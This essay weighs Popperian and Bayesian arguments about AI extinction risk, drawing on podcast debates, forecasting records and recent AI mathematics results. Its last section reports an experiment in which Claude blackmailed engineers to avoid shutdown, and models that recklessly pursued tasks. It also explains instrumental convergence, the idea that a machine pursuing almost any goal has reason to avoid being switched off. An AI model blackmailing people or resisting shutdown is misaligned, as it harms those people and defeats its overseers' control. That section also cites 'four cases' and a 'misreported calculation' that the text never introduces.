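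Masrani answers that the assumptions are optional. He calls the idea that beliefs come as numbers the credence assumption, and says that the supposed laws of rationality apply only to people who adopt it. Some people who work on such theorems also consider this assumption the weak point. A commentator in Bayesium's *Probability theory does not extend logic* agrees that the important step is the choice of one number per claim. Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival approach, uses two, one for how far the evidence supports a claim and one for how far it leaves the claim open. On the Bayesian side, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* announces a newer theorem meant to strengthen the case that probability is the only consistent way to extend logic to uncertain claims.

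Even if Masrani granted all the assumptions, his position on AI would be little weaker, because the theorems show only that a person's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 0.9 and survival 0.1 meets that requirement, and so does someone who gives them 0.0001 and 0.9999. Neither Cox's theorem nor a Dutch book argument can show that Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is better than either of these.

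Declining to state a credence doesn't excuse anyone from making choices, however. Shapira offered to put up $1,000 against $10 on the coming presidential election and let his guests take either side. Chugg accepted. A bet of $10 to win $1,000 is worth taking, on average, if the chance of winning exceeds

$$\frac{10}{10 + 1000} \approx 1\%,$$

so a person who cares only about the average return and would take either side treats the candidate's chances as lying between about 1% and 99%. Chugg granted that he would refuse at some point if Shapira kept cutting the $1,000, and that Shapira could call the result an expected value if he liked. He only insisted that it was a different kind of quantity from a statistician's expected value. Masrani was harsher. He described such sums as made-up probabilities multiplied by made-up values, which add up to one more made-up number.

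The election bet suggests a middle position, in which a person's uncertainty is a range of probabilities. Someone whose range for a candidate runs from 40% to 60% will pay up to 40 cents for the one-dollar ticket, sell it for 60 cents or more, and not trade at prices in between. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this person. Someone whose range for extinction from AI runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5 would consider it more likely than Ord's asteroid catastrophe, but couldn't say whether it is more likely than his engineered pandemic.

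Giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number answers most of Chugg's complaint about false precision, but it leaves many decisions open, such as Shivani's choice between AI safety and malaria nets. If a billion dollars might cut the risk by anything from one in 100 billion to one in 100,000, the range includes the break-even point of about 3 in 10 billion, so the calculation doesn't settle where she should give. Somebody also has to defend the ends of the range, which may themselves be hunches. And if a person starts from complete ignorance, with a range from 0 to 1, updating by Bayes' theorem will usually leave the range unchanged however much evidence arrives. Even so, a range would let Chugg express the comparisons he already makes without claiming more knowledge than he has.

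### The forecasting record

At the end of the debate, Chugg called betting the biggest challenge to his view. If people who put probabilities on events do far better than chance, he would have to explain why, but he doubted that they do. He said that superforecasters, the top performers in Tetlock's tournaments, typically have a Brier score of about 0.2, which he took to mean that they are right 60 to 65% of the time. He also said that a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reduced the superforecasters' reported 30% advantage over experts to about 10%, which was not statistically significant.

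A Brier score is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where *p* is the probability someone gave to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Always saying 50% earns 0.25, and perfect foresight earns 0. Chugg's translation of 0.2 is on the low side. For a forecaster who is equally confident about every question, and right as often as that confidence implies,

$$p(1-p) = 0.2, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.72.$$

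Someone who is rightly certain about a fifth of the questions and has no idea about the rest also scores 0.2, but is right only 60% of the time, so the two can't be told apart by score alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, gives a more direct measure of accuracy from Tetlock's project. On average, forecasters were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% by chance. Chugg said that if superforecasters' accuracy kept climbing, through 70% and 75% to 80% or 85%, it would come close to refuting him. The 75% figure doesn't quite meet that test, because it includes days just before a question closed, when the answer may have been obvious. The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they must be halved to compare them with Chugg's.

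Shapira objected that the test was unfair, since no one can be highly accurate about events that are close to coin tosses. He preferred to test calibration, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. On the prediction market Manifold, he said, such events happened 68% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative, by giving every question the average rate for its type. Chugg added that a market price needn't match anyone's belief. If half the traders think an event has a 25% chance and the other half think it has a 75% chance, the price may settle at 50%. Traders also choose to bet on questions they think they know something about.

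Masrani said that the good calibration held only for short horizons, perhaps a year. Shapira took this as conceding nearly everything. The calibration does count against Masrani's remark that such numbers are meaningless, because these markets cover wars and political crises for which nobody has data from repeated trials. But that evidence doesn't extend to forecasts that run to the end of the century.

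Markets are poorly suited to estimating the risk of extinction because nobody could collect the winnings from betting on it. Masrani complained that Shapira trusted markets until they disagreed with him, but Shapira was right about this incentive problem. Shapira instead offered a private bet in which he would take $1,000 now and pay back at least double in twenty years, by which time he thought there was about an even chance that the world would have ended. The terms of such a bet also depend on how much each side wants money now and whether it trusts the other to pay, so they don't translate directly into a probability.

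AI may soon show whether human forecasters are near a limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives superforecasters 70.6% and the best language models 67.9% on its test, ForecastBench. These percentages are an index computed from Brier scores, not shares of correct answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI forecasters could level off near the best humans or pull far ahead within a year or two. Levelling off would fit Chugg's view that superforecasters are running into hard limits on what anyone can know, while a large AI lead would mean he was wrong about where those limits lie.

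In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The largest error concerned original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them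 in September 2026.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, though forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that the project's scenario had put OpenAI's revenue at $18 billion, close to the actual $20 billion, while forecasters in a survey had underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd says most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP so far.

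This partly supports Chugg. Forecasters did worst on new mathematical discoveries, as Popper's argument about future knowledge would suggest. But they underestimated progress, so their record doesn't support dismissing powerful AI as science fiction. Because the forecasts were numerical, other people could also see who was wrong and by how much, which is what Chugg asks of good ideas. Todd attributed his own errors to half expecting progress to return to its slower pre-2024 pace and to misreading how benchmark scores rise. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

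We can learn far less from checking a P(doom) against the outcome. Suppose one person gives extinction this century a probability of 1 in 10 and another gives it 1 in 10,000. If humanity survives, that favours the second estimate by a ratio of only 0.9999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. We can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but getting from those forecasts to extinction takes an argument about what a superintelligence could do and why it would do it.

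## Superintelligence and whether machines can create knowledge

Chugg and Masrani distrust that argument partly because they agree with Popper that the growth of knowledge starts with a new guess. A machine that could do everything people do would therefore have to come up with new guesses too, and they don't think anyone knows how to build such a machine. Shapira thinks mathematics already supplies an outline of how to do it.

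### Where hypotheses come from

Masrani raised the question in the first debate, Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), by asking Shapira where hypotheses come from. A person can use Bayes' theorem to revise the probability of a hypothesis only after somebody has thought of it.

Shapira answered with Solomonoff induction, a procedure that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every computer program that outputs data as a hypothesis about the world. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs whose output contradicts the observations drop out. The total weight behind a string of observations *x* is then

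$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\ \text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

and the probability that the next bit will be a 1 is roughly $M(x1)/M(x)$. Nobody ever has to invent a hypothesis, because the sum already includes every one that a computer can express.

No computer can carry out the procedure, because no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever produce more output. Shapira accepts this and says he approximates the ideal. He compares the ideal to a chess program that looks ahead through every possible move. Such a program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, but he says whoever thought of it had made progress towards superhuman chess.

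Chugg granted the point about chess but objected that an ideal nobody can compute is by definition not what happens in people's heads, so it can't explain how the mind narrows an endless space of ideas to a few good ones. New ideas also change the probabilities people already have. Suppose someone divides their credence between two explanations, 0.7 and 0.3, and then thinks of a third. Its share has to come from the other two, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much to take. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it includes the third explanation from the start.

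Masrani admitted that Popperians have no answer either. Popper began with trial and error and left psychologists and neuroscientists to explain where the trials come from. Masrani said that explaining this would amount to solving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle any problem a person can.

An explanation of creativity might well let someone program it, but people could also build a creative machine without one. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding how creativity works. A commenter quoted in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blog post by a former AI doomer, argues that training could do the same for machines. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. If creativity helps the program solve problems, the commenter expects enough training to select for it.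 Chugg's objection to Solomonoff induction doesn't apply to this argument.

### Bold theories and probable ones

Masrani also argued that Bayesians want the wrong thing from a theory. In Popper's sense, the content of a theory is everything that follows logically from it, so a theory has more content the more it rules out. "Today is Monday and it is raining" has more content than "today is Monday", but it is less probable. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever the day, then

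$$P(\text{Monday and rain}) = \frac{1}{7} \times 0.3 \approx 0.04,$$

against 0.14 for Monday alone. A tautology such as "it is raining or it is not" rules out nothing and has a probability of 1. Masrani concluded that science, which wants bold theories with high content, must want low probability. Someone who only wanted high probability could fill the textbooks with tautologies.

A Bayesian can reply that a bold theory starts with a low probability but has the most to gain. By Bayes' theorem,

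$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}.$$

If a theory guarantees an observation that otherwise seemed to have a 1% chance, making that observation multiplies the theory's probability by 100, say from 0.001 to 0.1. If the observation was 90% likely anyway, it multiplies the theory's probability by only about 1.1. A tautology's probability doesn't rise at all, because a tautology makes no observation more likely.

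This reply doesn't answer the whole argument. Masrani is right that a theory can never be more probable than one of its own consequences, however many tests it passes, so Bayesians need some further reason to prefer the theory. They can say it is more informative or more useful, but then probability is not their only aim. His example of Einstein and Newton works less well. He said Einstein's theory has more content because Newton's can be derived from it, but Newton's laws follow only approximately. If they followed exactly, the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory gets slightly wrong, would refute Einstein's theory as well.

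In their notes to the episode, Chugg and Masrani also cite a disproof of probabilistic induction that is meant to cover Solomonoff's version. The best-known argument of this kind is one that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in 1983. They split a hypothesis *H* into two claims, "*H* or *E*" and "if *E*, then *H*", which together are equivalent to *H*. The evidence *E* guarantees the "*H* or *E*" part. They took the conditional to be the part that goes beyond the evidence, and showed that

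$$P(\text{if } E, \text{ then } H \mid E) - P(\text{if } E, \text{ then } H) = -\bigl(1 - P(H \mid E)\bigr)\bigl(1 - P(E)\bigr),$$

which is never positive. In the earlier example of rain and dark clouds, seeing the clouds lowers the probability of "if there are clouds, it will rain" from 0.86 to 0.63. The algebra is correct. But the conditional had a high probability beforehand mainly because it counts as true on every cloudless morning. The probability of rain itself still rises from 0.3 to 0.63, and that is what matters to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

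The same applies to extinction from AI. A government deciding on precautions wants to know whether the danger is real. The boldness of the claim doesn't help answer that, even though a scientist may prefer a bold theory to a safe one.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch's test, that changing the details of a good explanation would spoil it, bears more directly on the dispute about AI. Masrani gave the example of explaining the sunrise by a happy god, which would work just as well with six gods or an angry one. If the explanation is instead that the Earth is a spinning sphere, changing the sphere to a cube changes the predicted sunrise. He suggested applying the same test to the claim that a superintelligence could create a new reality whenever it liked.

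Shapira pressed Chugg on what the test measures. He imagined an ancient Greek whose thousand-year-old text describes the sun god Helios in fifty fixed details, including his golden sandals. Chugg answered that content mattered more here, because the fifty details lead to no new predictions, whereas the theory of a tilted Earth going round the Sun also accounts for the seasons. Shapira then imagined adding inert angels to the theory of the spinning Earth. He thought their only fault was that they lengthened the theory, which Solomonoff's weights already penalise. Masrani answered that short theories can be bad, and that homeopathy might take fewer bits to state than the periodic table.

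Masrani conceded that the test is a matter of degree, with no clear line between explanations that pass and those that fail. He called the test "rather useless" for criticising other people, since it won't persuade an astrologer, but valuable for criticising one's own ideas.

Shapira's best challenge involved a drunk at a party who flips a coin ten times, gets seven heads and three tails in no obvious pattern, and announces that the coin will always land in exactly that sequence. The drunk's theory is rich in content and seems hard to vary, while "the coin is fair" could easily be changed to "the coin lands heads 70% of the time". Masrani said he would flip the coin again. When Shapira ruled that out, Chugg said the drunk's theory was implausible because a coin has no memory and a thumb can't control it that well. Shapira said he would call this judgment a prior probability, and Masrani called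 it common sense.

The ten flips favour the drunk's theory, which gave the results a probability of 1, over the fair coin, which gave them 1 in 1,024. But a program that stores a patternless sequence of ten flips needs about ten extra bits, which cuts its starting weight by the same factor. Solomonoff induction would therefore leave the two theories roughly level, apart from any background knowledge about coins and thumbs, which both sides ended up relying on. Masrani's wish to flip again was sensible, because a fair coin would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating the sequence. Extinction allows no repeat trial, so both sides have to argue from what they already know about the machines.

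### Language models and faster minds

Chugg said in the 2024 debate that he didn't think large language models and deep learning were the right path to AGI. He argued this more fully in a later conversation on *Increments*, apparently from 2025, which Deep Dish transcribes in part. Enthusiasts often point out that neural networks are universal function approximators, meaning that for any reasonable function, some network approximates it as closely as desired. They conclude that if the brain computes a function, a network can do what the brain does. Chugg replied that the universal approximation theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and that the network may have to be exponentially large. Listing a function of 100 inputs, with ten possible values for each, would take $10^{100}$ entries. He thought people should instead discuss the actual training data, optimisers and architectures.

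That is a good answer to the enthusiasts, but it gives no reason to think that existing networks will fail. Whether they fail now depends on what they do in practice, so results could refute Chugg's own view of deep learning.

In the same conversation, Chugg disagreed with Masrani about speed. Masrani thought a person with a computer already thinks at the speed of silicon, so an AGI would add little. He said a fast machine could generate hypotheses about why people sleep, for example, but someone would still have to recruit participants and build apparatus. Chugg agreed that physical experiments are the ultimate bottleneck. But he denied that people had handed most of their thinking to computers, since those doing creative work still think "at the speed of meat". He asked Masrani to imagine a copy of the Earth where everyone had a silicon brain, and expected the two societies to diverge rapidly.

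How much speed matters depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If thinking is 60% of the work, speeding it up a millionfold makes the project only 2.5 times as fast, compared with about 100 times if thinking is 99% of the work. Masrani's argument therefore has some force in medicine but hardly any in mathematics, where researchers rarely need experiments. The blog's author sided with Chugg but moved slightly closer to the doomers' view.

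Chugg's position here also limits what he can take from Deutsch. Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and that an AGI would be a person in the same sense. Chugg accepts this and concludes that no mind could be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. But an AI that had ordinary good ideas thousands of times faster than people do would be a superintelligence, even if people could understand every one of those ideas.

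Shapira announced that the second debate would cover creativity, how far intelligence could exceed the human level, and two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis says that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Instrumental convergence says that most goals give a machine reasons to keep running and acquire resources, since it can't make paperclips if it has been switched off. Together, the claims are meant to explain why a superintelligence might harm people without hating them.

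On the Deutschian view, a universal explainer can criticise its own goals and listen to reason, as people can. Deep Dish defends a version of this but prints a reader's reply that a paperclip maximiser could explain its reasons and carry on making paperclips. The blog's author concedes that serial killers and dictators are universal explainers too. So a powerful agent isn't safe just because it could be persuaded. The author's stronger objection was that language models wouldn't become agents.

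Masrani was the more dismissive of the two hosts. He compared AI doom to the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse, and he called superintelligence and paperclips science fiction. But he accepted that autonomous weapons and facial recognition were huge problems that people had to work on. He also said he hadn't read all of Yudkowsky and might have missed something that would change his mind. The Rapture is a poor comparison because the argument for AI doom depends on claims about what machines can do and whether they stay within their instructions, and people can check those claims well before any catastrophe.

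Neither host seems to have changed sides in 2025. In *Disbelieving AI 2027*, they argued against a bleak video about superintelligence from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. For Increments' *The Uses and Abuses of Statistics* (2025), they invited Ben Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist they introduced as perhaps even more suspicious of Bayesianism and AI doom than they were. That November, in Increments' *Is AI Just a Tool?* (2025), Masrani set out to defend the view that AI is "just a tool" against the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

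### What AI did in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test of the 2024 claims, because Chugg and Masrani had both said which part of it is creative. Shapira had described a mathematician as searching, in effect, through the set of all formal proofs. Chugg replied that a computer can check a written proof, but that coming up with the proof is the hard part. Masrani said that in some sense nobody could automate this, because new problems demand entirely new techniques. His example was the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

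Since then, an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result Shapira covered on his show. OpenAI also published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Both results count against Masrani's claim, but the Millennium Prize result is stronger evidence because specialists had already tried the known methods on that problem for decades. The geometry result doesn't by itself show that a machine invented a technique, since a disproof may need only a well-chosen counterexample. Masrani also appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that no consistent list of axioms that a program could generate settles every question in arithmetic. But that limit applies equally to human mathematicians who work from those axioms, and it doesn't prevent a machine from finding a new technique.

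The results count against Chugg less directly. He had said that deep learning wasn't the path to AGI, and a system can prove great theorems without being able to do everything people do. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a checker can immediately determine whether an attempt has succeeded. Deep Dish had predicted excellent performance in such fields and much slower progress on messy problems, where nobody can score an answer quickly. People had also posed both problems, so the results don't yet show that a machine can decide which questions are worth asking.

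Still, Popperians had treated the lack of discoveries by language models as evidence for their view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge hadn't discovered anything new, and Deep Dish reported that followers of Popper and Deutsch were "completely unsurprised". If the absence of discoveries supported their view, discoveries have to count against it. They could now say that these problems took less creativity than everyone had supposed, or that real creativity lies in choosing problems. Either might be true. But if they revise their notion of creativity whenever a machine meets it, the notion is easy to vary, and Masrani recommends the "hard to vary" test for this sort of self-criticism.

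### Misbehaviour and extinction

A machine that can create knowledge needn't be dangerous, so the case for doom also needs evidence about behaviour. The blog Deep Dish discussed an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed engineers who threatened to shut it down, and its author said that researchers had prompted the model to act a part. Even if that is right, a model that plays a blackmailer when the situation suggests the part might also do so outside an experiment. A reader quoted on the blog argues that a system is dangerous if it behaves as though it had harmful goals, whether or not it has them. The claim that language models aren't true agents is therefore less reassuring.

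People made the original mistake, and the models had been asked to attack something, but Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases. Nothing in them required a survival instinct or a lasting goal of the model's own. A system can do damage simply by carrying on with its task, so the claim that language models aren't true agents is less reassuring.

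However, blackmail in an experiment and a misreported calculation are far less serious than extinction. A catastrophe on the scale Shapira fears would require systems able to cause it and to keep people from stopping them in time. Neither example lets us estimate how likely that is.

The blog's author would rather nobody built an AGI for now, but doubts that language models will lead to one. The author also admits having no proof that an AGI would threaten human existence, and does not estimate the likelihood. The author's concern is that people are already dangerous to each other and to other intelligent species, and a mind of the same kind that thought far faster might be more so. Deutsch dislikes precautionary arguments like this, so even people who share his account of knowledge can disagree about whether to build an AGI.
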